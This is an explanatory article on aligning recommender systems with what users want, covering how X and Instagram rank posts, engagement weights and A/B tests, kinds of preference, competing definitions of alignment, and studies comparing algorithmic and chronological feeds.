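# Aligning recommender systems with what users want: meanings, methods and limits

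## How does a recommender decide what to show?

A recommender system (or recommender) is software that selects and orders items for each person who uses a service. The items can be posts, videos, songs, films, news stories or things to buy. A search engine also ranks items, but it responds to a query, while a recommender mostly works without one. On social media, the list a recommender produces is called the feed. The platform is the company or service that runs the recommender. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) traces the technology to the "collaborative filtering" systems of the 1990s. Most recommenders still work as those did, by finding patterns across users, such as that people who liked one item also liked another.

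Much of what people read, watch and buy online now reaches them through recommender systems. Researchers have therefore begun to ask how to align these systems with the people they are meant to serve, though they disagree about what "aligned" means. Recommenders work in much the same way whichever meaning one prefers.

### From millions of items to one screen

A large platform holds far more items than a complex model could evaluate in the second or so it takes an app to open. The recommender therefore works in stages, first narrowing down the items with methods that need little computation, then applying more demanding methods to those that remain.

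X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest place to follow this process in detail because it has published large parts of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the roughly 615,000 lines of the 2025 release and traced one post through the system from start to finish. The post was a reply by an author with X's paid blue checkmark, on its way to a viewer who does not follow that author.

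First, X's software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts for each viewer. Some come from accounts the viewer follows, and the rest come from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, through about 35 sources. One tool for finding this second group sorts about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities of interest, which lets X estimate how closely a post matches a viewer's tastes. X then drops duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen and posts more than 48 hours old. The software adds further facts to each remaining post, such as whether its author has a checkmark.

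Next, a machine-learning model trained on records of what people did with earlier posts estimates how likely this viewer is to react to this post in each of 15 ways, such as liking, replying to or reposting it. A probability of 0.10 for a like means that the model predicts about ten likes per hundred similar showings. Such reactions are called engagement, a general term for observable behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Watching a video to the end counts as engagement whether or not the viewer is glad to have watched it.

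The system multiplies each of the 15 predictions by its own weight and adds the results to get the post's score. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top.

X then multiplies some scores by correction factors. By default, the code multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75 and that of a reply by another 0.75, so Bekavac and Mayer's reply, which comes from a stranger, keeps 0.5625 of its score. A further factor spreads the places among different authors so that one prolific account does not fill the screen. If X has switched them on, four filters remove posts that Grok, X's large language model, labels as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Finally, the software inserts advertisements and about twenty other modules, such as suggestions of accounts to follow.

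### What a feed predicts today

Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a public disclosure updated on 29 June 2026, describes much the same order for Instagram. The system collects posts from the accounts a person follows and removes those that break Instagram's rules. A lightweight model then cuts the number of posts to roughly 700. Heavier models make their predictions, and the system scores about 500 posts and tries to balance types of content. Posts from accounts the person does not follow come from a second recommender, which Meta describes in *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*.

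Meta also lists some of the things it predicts, with the signals behind each. A selection:

| What the system predicts | Some of the signals it uses |
|---|---|
| How likely you are to enjoy the post | Whether you like, comment or reshare; how long you spend on the post |
| How likely you are to skip it | Whether it is a photo, video or carousel; how skippable it is next to its neighbours |
| How likely you are to send it to someone privately | Whether it is informative (news, reviews, how-tos); whether you open the sharing menu and pick a recipient |
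| How long you will spend on it | How much text lies over the photo; how often you tapped the reshare button in the past 28 days |
| Whether the first post will keep you in the feed | Whether you saw it for at least 3 seconds; how long the rest of your visit lasts |

The signals listed under "enjoy" in the first row are likes, comments, reshares and seconds spent, which track behavior rather than a state of mind. The last row concerns the length of the visit more than the merits of the post. Meta gives no weights in this disclosure, so an outsider can learn what Instagram predicts but not how much each prediction counts.

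### Adding up the predictions

How much each one counts can matter a great deal. Take an invented platform that predicts only two reactions and scores every post like this:

Score = 1 × P(like) + 10 × P(reply)

A recommender might score each post as P(like) + 10 × P(reply), where P(like) is the probability that the viewer will like the post and P(reply) is the probability that the viewer will reply. Post A, a pleasant holiday photo, has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Post B, a confrontational post about parking, has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54. The recommender ranks Post B higher, even though the viewer is less than half as likely to like it.

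Now keep the predictions and change the weight on replies:

| Weight on a reply | Score of post A | Score of post B | On top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 | A |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.09 | A |
| 1.5 | 0.115 | 0.115 | Tie |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.54 | B |

The posts and viewers are the same in every row. Post B wins whenever the platform values a reply at more than one and a half likes, and no amount of data about likes and replies can determine whether a reply is worth that much. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) draw the same distinction for X between forecasting how users will react and deciding what each reaction is worth, which they call "a judgment made by the platform". They add that a plain sum makes reactions interchangeable. If a reply is weighted at 10 likes, a post that nobody will reply to can make up for each missing reply with ten extra likes.

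In 2023, X gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so a reply counted as much as 27 likes. X may have weighted replies so heavily because they take more effort than likes, though a reply can also be hostile. In the 2025 code, all 30 ranking weights default to zero and the real values are stored elsewhere, so Bekavac and Mayer could establish which reactions X predicts but not which ones it rewards. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X released a larger body of code in August 2026, including the parameters for weighing signals. The reply weight had fallen to 5.0. X says the 2026 system still ranks posts by a weighted combination of predicted reactions, with posts from followed accounts and from strangers in one list.

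Weights can also be negative. Suppose the invented platform adds a third term, −50 × P(not interested). If post B has a 0.01 chance of being marked "not interested", its score falls from 0.54 to 0.04. Post A, with a chance of 0.001, falls only to 0.15 and returns to the top. X does something very similar. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentator's running account of the public code, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December, compared with 0.708 for a like. A predicted "not interested" therefore cancels almost 79 predicted likes. The weights multiply these predictions, which are made before the viewer presses anything.

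Such figures date quickly because platforms often adjust their weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned about the 2023 numbers. But new weights do not always change the feed much. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system using posts about the 2024 US election, then swapped in the August 2026 weights. The two orderings had a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. This is probably because posts that attract one kind of reaction tend to attract the others too. The weights decide the order for posts like A and B, which attract much more of one kind of reaction than another.

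### Shops, songs and films

A recommender's objective is the quantity engineers build it to maximise. The objective of the invented platform above is the expected number of likes plus ten times the expected number of replies.

An online shop can rank products by expected profit. Suppose a shopper has a 2% chance of buying a kettle that earns the shop £15, and a 5% chance of buying a toaster that earns it £4. The expected profit is 30p for the kettle and 20p for the toaster, so the kettle ranks first, although the shopper is more likely to buy the toaster. Stray and colleagues report that direct optimisation for profit is most advanced in online shopping, where a sale follows soon after a recommendation and the shop can count it.

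A film or music service funded by subscriptions earns money when subscribers keep paying, and earns nothing extra when they play one more song. Stray and colleagues observe that current recommenders cope badly with outcomes as distant as whether someone will still be subscribed next year. In practice, the service can predict nearer outcomes, such as whether a listener will skip a track or finish an album, and hope that these lead to renewal. It also has to consider musicians and film-makers, because its recommender divides the audience's attention among them. Social platforms funded by advertising often use separate recommenders for posts and advertisements, each with its own objective. Some news publishers run recommenders without intending to make money from them.

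### How a version gets launched

A number like 13.5 comes partly from engineers' hunches and then from trials on users. In an A/B test, a platform randomly divides users into groups, gives each group a different version of the recommender and compares what the groups do. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the version.

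Suppose the invented platform sets the weight on replies in its score to 10 for half a million users and to 1 for another half million. Two weeks later, 61.0% of the first group open the app on a typical day, compared with 61.4% of the second. Chance would very rarely produce such a difference between groups that large. The platform launches the second version for everyone, although the second group may well have written fewer replies.

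That decision was based on retention, the extent to which users keep coming back. Platforms commonly track it through daily active users, the number of people who use the service on a given day. Knott, Hannah and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* that companies running these experiments mainly measure engagement. But Tom Cunningham, a former data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, argues in *Ranking by engagement* (2023) that a platform's leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to increase it. He points out that most listed platforms report a single non-financial figure each quarter, the number of active users, and says he knows of none that publishes its total engagement.

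The two accounts are more compatible than they may seem. Cunningham also notes in *Ranking by Engagement* that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement. In experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently return more often and spend more time than people with chronological feeds. A team can raise engagement within a month, and doing so has generally raised retention too. Selection therefore happens at two levels. Each time someone opens the app, the recommender picks the posts with the highest scores, and every few weeks the company picks the scoring rule that retains the most people.

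*Retentive Relevance* surveyed users of a social media platform about individual pieces of content and found that their answers predicted next-day return better than engagement did. A model trained to estimate those answers was then used to adjust scores at the last stage of ranking. In a 14-day A/B test, engagement, retention and content quality all improved. This supports asking users questions, but a test of that length cannot detect a benefit or harm that takes a year to appear.

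Platforms run tests of this kind continually. Many settings in X's code can differ between experiment groups, so two people who open the app at the same time may see posts ranked by different scoring rules.

### What users want, and how well off they are

A platform that ranks by predicted engagement treats users' behaviour as evidence of what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes this as optimising for revealed preference, meaning what a person's behaviour suggests they want. For example, someone who watches nine clips of road accidents in a row has a revealed preference for such clips.

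A stated preference is what a person says they want, for example in a survey or a written instruction. A viewer may watch nine clips and then tick "show me fewer videos like this".

A reflective preference is what a person would endorse after thinking it over with the relevant information. After reading a log of the past month, the viewer might decide that an occasional accident clip is harmless, but that they should have spent most of those evenings on the piano lessons further down the list.

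User welfare is how well off the users are. In formal models, researchers assign each user a number, called a utility, and add up the numbers. A change to the feed that raises one user's utility by 3 and lowers another's by 1 raises user welfare by 2. Satisfying any of the three kinds of preference may or may not make a person better off.

Of these, revealed preference is by far the easiest to observe, because every scroll provides evidence of it. Surveys take users' time and most people ignore them, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute judges their use as a recommendation signal to be "far from pervasive". Reflective preference is harder to observe than either, because it depends on thinking that most people haven't done when they're looking at their phones.

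## What does it mean to align a recommender?

The idea of aligning recommenders owes much to *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a 2019 post by Vendrov and Nixon on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of them worry about advanced AI, and they already used "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Vendrov and Nixon applied the word to systems that billions of people already used, such as the Facebook feed and YouTube's homepage. They wrote that platforms optimise these systems for clicks, time spent and daily active users because such numbers are easy to measure and improve, even though they are only weakly related to what users care about.

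Vendrov and Nixon used "alignment" to mean any work that brings widely used recommenders closer to their users' values. Above all, they wanted recommenders to optimise for the user's "extrapolated volition", which is nearly the same as reflective preference. They also wanted recommenders to be easier for users to steer and less likely to show them something traumatising. One of their proposals is for the platform to give each user a monthly summary of how much time they spent on politics, sport, entertainment and education. The user enters the split they would like, and the recommender moves towards it.

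Their main argument, though, was that recommenders would be good practice for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Intelligence agencies and companies try to game recommenders every day, so a recommender that resists them has passed a harder test than in-house testers could set. A system that helps a user "become physically fit" has to learn a messier goal than one that wins a simple game. With so many users, researchers would soon find out which methods fail. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that solving alignment for recommenders would solve 1–10% of it for AGI. Researchers can now practise on chatbots, which weakens this argument.

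They estimated the direct benefit from the time people spent on such services, which they put at 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million person-years every year. If aligned recommenders made that time 1% better, the gain would be worth a million years of healthy life annually. The estimate depends on the 1%, which is a guess, and Vendrov expressed "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

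They also saw ways the project could backfire. A platform could use the same methods to increase users' anger instead of reducing it. And people who come to trust aligned recommenders might trust more capable AI too readily, even if the methods that worked on recommenders fail on it.

### From users to everyone affected

Vendrov and Nixon soon widened the definition in a more academic paper with three other researchers, *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021). The paper starts from the general problem of making an AI system act on the values of its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. A recommender acts for several parties at once, so the paper defines the "recommender alignment problem" as aligning recommendations with the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole. These goals can conflict. A video that spreads a false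 rumour about vaccines can harm society even if it delights its viewer and sells advertisements.

They declined to say how to rank these goals. They wrote that there is no single definition of value for a recommender to follow, partly because neither philosophers nor citizens agree on one, and partly because so much depends on context.

Stray and colleagues are equally cautious in their large 2022 synthesis. They describe alignment as getting AI systems to enact the intentions of their designers and users, even though nobody can specify the right action for every case. They define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, and they offer no general theory of how to align a recommender with values. Instead, they merged several earlier lists of values and had about 40 people connected with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, rate each value. These values can conflict.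 If someone asks for dieting videos and the platform can infer that this person has an eating disorder, respecting the user's control would mean showing the videos, while protecting the user's health would mean withholding them.

A recommender's designers need some idea of what a good choice is, as well as a list of harms to avoid. A news recommender that never shows a false story, for example, still has to choose among thousands of true ones.

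Engineers who build recommenders out of language models, the software behind chatbots, usually use "alignment" to mean further training on records of clicks and purchases until the model's predictions fit what users did. For Stray and colleagues, a recommender is aligned if its choices serve the goals of those it is meant to serve, which a model can fail to do even when it fits the records perfectly.

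### One viewer, five targets

A designer who accepts all this still has to choose a target, and the literature offers at least five. Suppose a viewer, Nadia, watches two hours of outrage videos every night, mostly clips of politicians and strangers behaving badly, and regrets it every morning.

| Target | What the designer looks at | What Nadia should see tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Two hours of viewing, night after night | More outrage |
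| Stated preference | Her answers and instructions | Depends on when someone asks: more, just after a good clip; less, at breakfast |
| Reflective preference | What she concludes after reviewing her past month | Probably much less outrage, though perhaps not none |
| Well-being | Her mood, her sleep, her satisfaction with life | Less outrage, if outrage is what makes her worse off |
| Editorial or social norms | Whether the clips are true, fair and important | The clips that pass, whether or not she regrets them |

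Engagement is a poor measure in Nadia's case because it no longer correlates with her own good. Stray and colleagues (2022) defined engagement as behaviour that people *think* correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else, and its defenders never claimed that watching is good in itself. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) suggests that her case is not unusual, because records of behaviour contain a disproportionate share of fast, emotional reactions. A platform that tracks retention might notice her regret if she deletes the app, but her retention figures will look excellent as long as she comes back every night.

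Ashton and Franklin (2022) use the term "guilty pleasure" for something a person enjoys while wishing not to enjoy it, as she does. That wish is a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. Someone who enjoys the same clips and is glad to enjoy them has a "righteous" pleasure. The two viewers could leave identical records, so a platform has to ask them to tell the difference. CHAI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022) summarises an article on preferences by Thorburn, Stray and Bengani with a similar message, that watching people's choices cannot reveal what they want or what is best for them.

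One way to learn what Nadia wants is to show her a summary of her month, give her time to think, and then ask how well it matches her goals. Stray and colleagues recommended this in 2021 and noted that some technology companies already use a version called the regret test. But Nadia may not have an answer before she is asked. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people in new situations form preferences by reflecting, so there is often no finished preference to extract. Nadia might answer differently if the summary read "60 hours of outrage" rather than "60 hours of current affairs", even though both labels could be accurate.

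Reflective preference and well-being can also conflict. Suppose she reviews the month and decides to keep watching an hour of videos about police misconduct each night, because she thinks somebody ought to know about it, even though it spoils her sleep. A platform that serves her reflective preference would keep showing her the videos, while one that serves her well-being would remove them over her considered objection. The second platform would also need a measure of well-being, and researchers have reached little consensus on how to define it. The standard surveys ask people how far they agree with statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent", and a change of feed may take months to change their answers, if it changes them at all.

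An editor might side with Nadia about the misconduct videos for a different reason, namely that the public should see them. Vendrov and Nixon worried that a recommender built to spare people anger would also hide things that deserve it, such as the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina.

For Nadia as first described, choosing among the last four targets matters less than deciding to stop optimising for engagement. Most of the four would show her fewer outrage clips tonight, though a survey taken at the wrong moment or an editor who finds the clips important might not. The choice matters much more for people who don't regret what they watch, and for people whose considered views are bad for them.

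### Whose goals count?

Most technical work aligns recommenders with users in a fairly narrow sense. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, describe a "user-centric" tradition that tries to match each person's recommendations to their history. If someone has watched 80% romance and 20% action, the list should contain roughly that mixture, because a recommender optimized only for accuracy tends to crowd out the action films. This protects minor interests but doesn't help a user whose history consists almost entirely of content that provokes outrage.

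Kruse and colleagues propose a "stakeholder-centric" alternative, in which a publisher sets a target mix of topics for its whole readership and software nudges everyone's recommendations towards it. Using data from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*, they tried two targets. One was the mix of topics in editors' curated article lists. The other gave every topic an equal share, so opinion would get as much space as news, although the dataset contains about seven times as many news articles. Neither target came from asking readers. That seems defensible for a newspaper, which people choose partly for its editors' judgement, but it is harder to defend for a platform whose users have never heard of the people setting the mix.

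A recommender can also affect people who do not use it. In 2021 Stray and colleagues gave the example of driving directions that send traffic through quiet neighbourhoods. Economists call this an externality, an effect of a choice on others that the chooser does not take into account. Users also care about what other users see, which is one reason they report misinformation.

In principle, social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, can handle all of this. The designer adds up utilities, as for user welfare, but includes every affected party, and picks the recommender with the highest expected total. Suppose Nadia's current feed is worth 2 to her, 6 to the platform and −3 to the people she quarrels with the next day, while a more varied feed is worth 4, 3 and 0. The varied feed wins by 7 to 5 if the designer counts everyone, and by 4 to 2 if the designer counts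 only Nadia. But if the designer counts Nadia and the platform, the current feed wins by 8 to 7. The result depends on who is included. The 2022 synthesis acknowledges that no method of adding up preferences is neutral about values, and that designers who adopt one have made a moral choice.

Letting the affected people make that choice has worked on a small scale. Stray and colleagues (2021) describe a service that matches donated food with volunteer drivers. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of their own views. For every match, these models ranked the options, and the rankings counted as votes. The researchers who ran the project reported a better distribution of food, and participants thought the result was fairer. This method is much easier to use with four groups who share a charitable purpose than with the users of a global video platform.

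### The case against preferences

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, reject preferences as the target altogether. Their long list of co-authors includes Vendrov.

They argue that a preference ranking records that a person puts A above B, but not why. Nadia's two hours could come from curiosity, loneliness, anger at injustice or habit, and the ranking would be the same. Philosophers and economists have tried to fix this by "laundering" preferences, for example by ignoring choices made under addiction or asking what the person would want with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody then has to decide what counts as addiction or full information. A theory of preferences can't settle that, so whoever does the laundering relies on an unacknowledged view of what is good for people. This is a serious objection to reflective preference as a target,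 and so to the "extrapolated volition" that Vendrov himself had advocated six years earlier.

Researchers commonly justify recommenders by saying that these systems estimate what users prefer and that satisfying preferences makes users better off. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) also disputes this justification, on different grounds, and concludes that recommenders lack a coherent normative foundation.

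Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value" instead. A thick model specifies what can count as a value and how values relate to one another, but not which values anyone should hold. They compare it to a grammar, which constrains sentences without dictating what people say. In one version, a value is something a person attends to when making a meaningful choice, and not only as a means to something else. An interviewer might ask Nadia what she notices about an evening that went well. If she says that she understood something about her town and could talk it over with her brother, the recommender can look for content that offers this, such as a good local news report rather than a clip of a stranger screaming in a car park.

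The best evidence for the approach concerns chatbots. Edelman and colleagues report a trial in which Klingefjord and colleagues interviewed Americans about how ChatGPT should respond to users, including a Christian girl considering an abortion. On reflection, some people moved from a flat instruction from the Bible to considerations such as giving her a chance to consult mentors she trusts. Participants then judged which values were wiser in which situations. In a representative sample, 89% thought the process and its output were fair, even if their own value had not won.

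That is encouraging, but a feed has to make thousands of small choices for each user, and Edelman and colleagues themselves call thick models "still mostly theoretical". The objection to laundering also applies to these models, because deciding that fads and mere means do not count as values is itself a judgement about what matters. Edelman and colleagues accept this and say it is better to make such judgements in the open. They are probably right, though that will do little to reassure users who reject the grammar.

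The proposal is also "full-stack", meaning that it covers more than the recommender. For example, a user may want meaningful connection, but the recommender measures engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. On this view, fixing only the recommender leaves in place the pressures that misaligned it.

### What builders and users mean by the same words

In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) interviewed 10 people who build the recommender of a Chinese platform for local services such as restaurant meals, and 20 people who use such platforms. They also used a literature review and two focus groups to settle on five values: recommendation quality, privacy, transparency, fairness and trustworthiness.

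Builders and users both cared about the five in general, but they often meant different things by them. For the builders, fairness mostly meant giving similar merchants similar exposure, because merchants whom nobody sees will leave. Users worried more about their own bills, and several suspected the platform of charging regular customers extra. The builders judged quality by averages such as the share of recommendations that people click, but one user said that a single repellent dish in the list could stop her eating anything. The builders had also attached short explanations to items, like "delicious and hygienic", to make the system more transparent, but many users either had never noticed them or thought them empty.

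Thirty interviews about one kind of platform cannot show how common these views are, and lunch is also low-stakes. The participants paid so little attention to control and autonomy that Chen and colleagues dropped both from their list, but Nadia might well consider them most important.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a finding by Dokoupil and Peska that users' beliefs about what a recommender optimises differ substantially from what it does optimise. This also complicates consulting users, because people who say they approve of a recommender's aims may be approving of aims it does not have.

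### Can anyone measure it?

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender read the 2019 post and commented, "I genuinely don't know what this means." How would anyone measure how well a recommender is aligned with its users' interests? People would rather have Netflix's recommendations than randomly chosen titles, so in that basic sense the system was already aligned. Without a better measure, nobody could tell whether alignment was improving.

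The engineer had considered the obvious answers. Viewers say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality crime shows. If Netflix served the documentaries and more people cancelled, would that show that those people truly preferred to have no Netflix? The engineer also thought that a subscription service is misaligned with its customers only if their own spending doesn't match what they want.

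Another commenter doubted even the comparison with random titles, having tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they took up more time than intended. They suggested a minimal standard: a recommender is aligned if the user is better off because it exists. Others proposed surveys, or checking whether the people autoplay keeps watching longest are also the ones who feel Netflix improves their lives. One suggested that panels of ordinary citizens decide what a recommender should prioritize.

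The engineer was right that no single number measures alignment, and Stray and colleagues said much the same two years later. But a platform that commits to one target can measure it, for example by showing a thousand users their past month on the platform and counting how many are content with it. Beating a random list is too easy a test, since a tobacconist who remembers a customer's brand also beats a random choice from the shelves. A monthly payment shows only that a customer prefers the service at that price to no service, not whether different recommendations would have served the customer better.

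A separate and more damaging criticism concerned the post's evidence. The post had linked recommenders to addiction, harm to relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation. A commenter named Rohin checked the four supporting links and found two news articles, a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and a paper about phones that did not necessarily implicate recommenders. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note to the post accepting that the evidence of concrete harm from recommenders was "quite weak and speculative". They maintained that their main argument did not depend on it, and one of them wrote that optimising for people's considered judgements would do good even if recommenders were causing no particular problem.

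A critic in the same thread disagreed, arguing that without a specific problem to fix, it is hard to know whether a change will help or hurt. People reflecting soberly on their viewing might remove all the "unvirtuous fun", find the result dull and stop using the service. The new recommender would also be nearly useless to anyone who wanted mindless fun. If Nadia stopped using her feed because it had become dull, whether the change had failed would depend on whether she was better off with the old feed than with none.

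## Do today's feeds give users what they say they want?

Nadia is fictional, but researchers have looked for the same gap between what real users watch and what they want. In an unusually thorough study in February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the posts that Twitter (now X) was about to show 806 American users, then asked those users about every post.

### What Twitter picked for 806 people

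The participants used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that copied the top ten posts from their algorithmic feed while keeping the page hidden. The researchers also fetched the ten newest posts from accounts that participant followed, as a chronological feed would have shown. They left out advertisements and shuffled the two sets together.

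For each post, participants said which emotions the author expressed, which emotions they felt, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If a post was political, they also judged how partisan it was and whether it attacked a political out-group (the side its author opposes), and they reported how it made them feel about their own side and the other side.

Earlier studies found that emotional posts attract more engagement, but that could be because people choose to follow emotional accounts. The chronological feed reflects those choices too, so a difference between the two feeds is evidence of the algorithm's effect.

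The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD means the average post in the algorithmic feed is angrier than about 68% of posts in the chronological one.

| Outcome | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 SD |
| Partisanship of the post | +0.24 SD |
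| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's feeling towards the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's feeling towards their own side | +0.08 SD |
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 SD |

Among political posts alone, the difference in authors' expressed anger was 0.75 SD. The algorithmic feed also left readers feeling more of every emotion Milli and colleagues measured, including sadness and anxiety. They had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention and people presumably return to what cheers them up. Results were similar when GPT-4, a language model, judged the posts' emotions and politics.

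The last two rows matter most here. Users preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but by so little that the average algorithmic post would beat only about 52% of chronological ones. Among political posts, they preferred the ones the algorithm had not picked. Yet people spent more time on Twitter with the engagement-ranked feed, so their behavior revealed a clear preference for it even though they stated hardly any.

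The audit examined the feed at a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Participants also had to consider every post, including those they would normally have scrolled past.

### A feed built from the answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked posts by stated preference. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not. From the roughly twenty posts they had for each user, they kept the ten highest-scoring and broke ties at random.

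This feed was happier than Twitter's and less angry, sad and anxious. It was also less partisan and contained less hostility, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. A conservative user would see fewer attacks on conservatives and about as many attacks on liberals as before. The simulated feed also did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how it left readers feeling about the two sides.

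Giving people what they ask for may therefore mean showing them more of what they already agree with. The small pool of posts could have exaggerated this effect. Twitter's algorithm had chosen about half of the posts for engagement, and a user who would have welcomed a civil post from the other side may not have had one to pick.

Many posts tie because there are only three possible scores. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without out-group hostility, hostile content fell sharply and users did not get more posts from their own side. This tie-break adds a value judgement that users didn't make, but it never overrides their answers.

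### Seven weeks on X

The audit covered an earlier version of X's feed, and X has changed its code several times since. A later experiment followed people for longer than the audit, which had them rate twenty posts.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, roughly three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of turning the algorithm on and off separately.

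Turning the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 SD. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 82% of those who moved to the algorithm used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. Neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off had a significant effect on well-being, though seven weeks is a short time to change how satisfied people are with their lives. The result is equally weak evidence against the claim that the algorithm makes its users miserable and the claim that the extra time does them much good.

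Turning the algorithm on also shifted people's political views to the right. Those users became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. Turning the algorithm off produced no comparable shift in either direction, even though that part of the experiment had about three times as many participants.

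Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry comes from changes in whom people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and political activists, and users who switched to it began following more conservative activists. Those accounts stay on a person's following list after the algorithm is turned off. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. The researchers acknowledge that people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed may differ from everyone else in ways the researchers could not measure, which might also explain some of the asymmetry.

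The result complicates the interpretation of the Twitter audit, in which Milli and colleagues treated the chronological feed as a record of users' own choices. They warned that an algorithm influences those choices over time. If it does, their baseline already included some of its effect, and they probably underestimated how much it had changed what people saw.

The two studies found different effects on how users feel about political opponents. In the audit, people felt worse about the other side immediately after reading a post. In the other study, seven weeks of using the algorithmic feed did not measurably increase dislike between the parties. The immediate reactions may fade, or feelings about the other party may be too settled to change in one summer.

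### Ten coins for eight posts

X's algorithm also showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) is relevant to whether users would have asked for that. It used data from late 2024 on Americans aged 18 to 24 who get news from social media.

Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Half the posts in each set came from low-quality sources, meaning untrustworthy, conspiratorial or fiercely partisan ones. Participants gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources but did not engage more with such posts in the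 mock feed.

Kim and colleagues counted someone as showing a gap if they engaged with a kind of low-quality post to which they gave one coin or none. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 showed a gap. But the definition is loose. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so a person could meet it without disliking low-quality news much. The researchers dropped the other four because they wanted to interview people with a gap, and their final sample was 20.

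In the interviews, each participant built a feed from 15 real Facebook posts for an imaginary user, who was either a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement-ranked feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, and put more trustworthy sources at the top. One participant recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then getting many more.

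Unlike the simulated Twitter feed, these feeds kept a mix of political views, partly because the supply of posts was deliberately balanced and nearly a third of the participants were independents. The task probably mattered too. Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see themselves, while Kim and colleagues asked them to act as a designer choosing for somebody else. People may well think an imaginary 18-year-old should see balanced news and still prefer posts from their own side in their own feeds.

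### Asking about the whole feed

According to YouGov's poll report *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest users of social media, 38% prefer chronological feeds and 44% prefer algorithmic ones.

Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), which covered a YouGov poll on this question at the end of August, suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. Or people who like algorithmic feeds may spend more time on them. Age might also explain the whole difference between heavy and lighter users, if the heaviest users are mostly young. An earlier YouGov poll found that adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%.

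The answers also depend on how the question is asked. When YouGov asked people to rate each system separately, 76% thought chronological order a good idea and 48% thought algorithmic order was, so at least 24% must have approved of both. The detailed results in YouGov's *Social Media Preferences* show a proportionally wider gap in strong approval, with 41% calling chronological order "very good" and 15% saying so of the algorithm. Depending on the question, it is accurate to report either that about half of Americans like algorithmic feeds or that only about a quarter prefer them.

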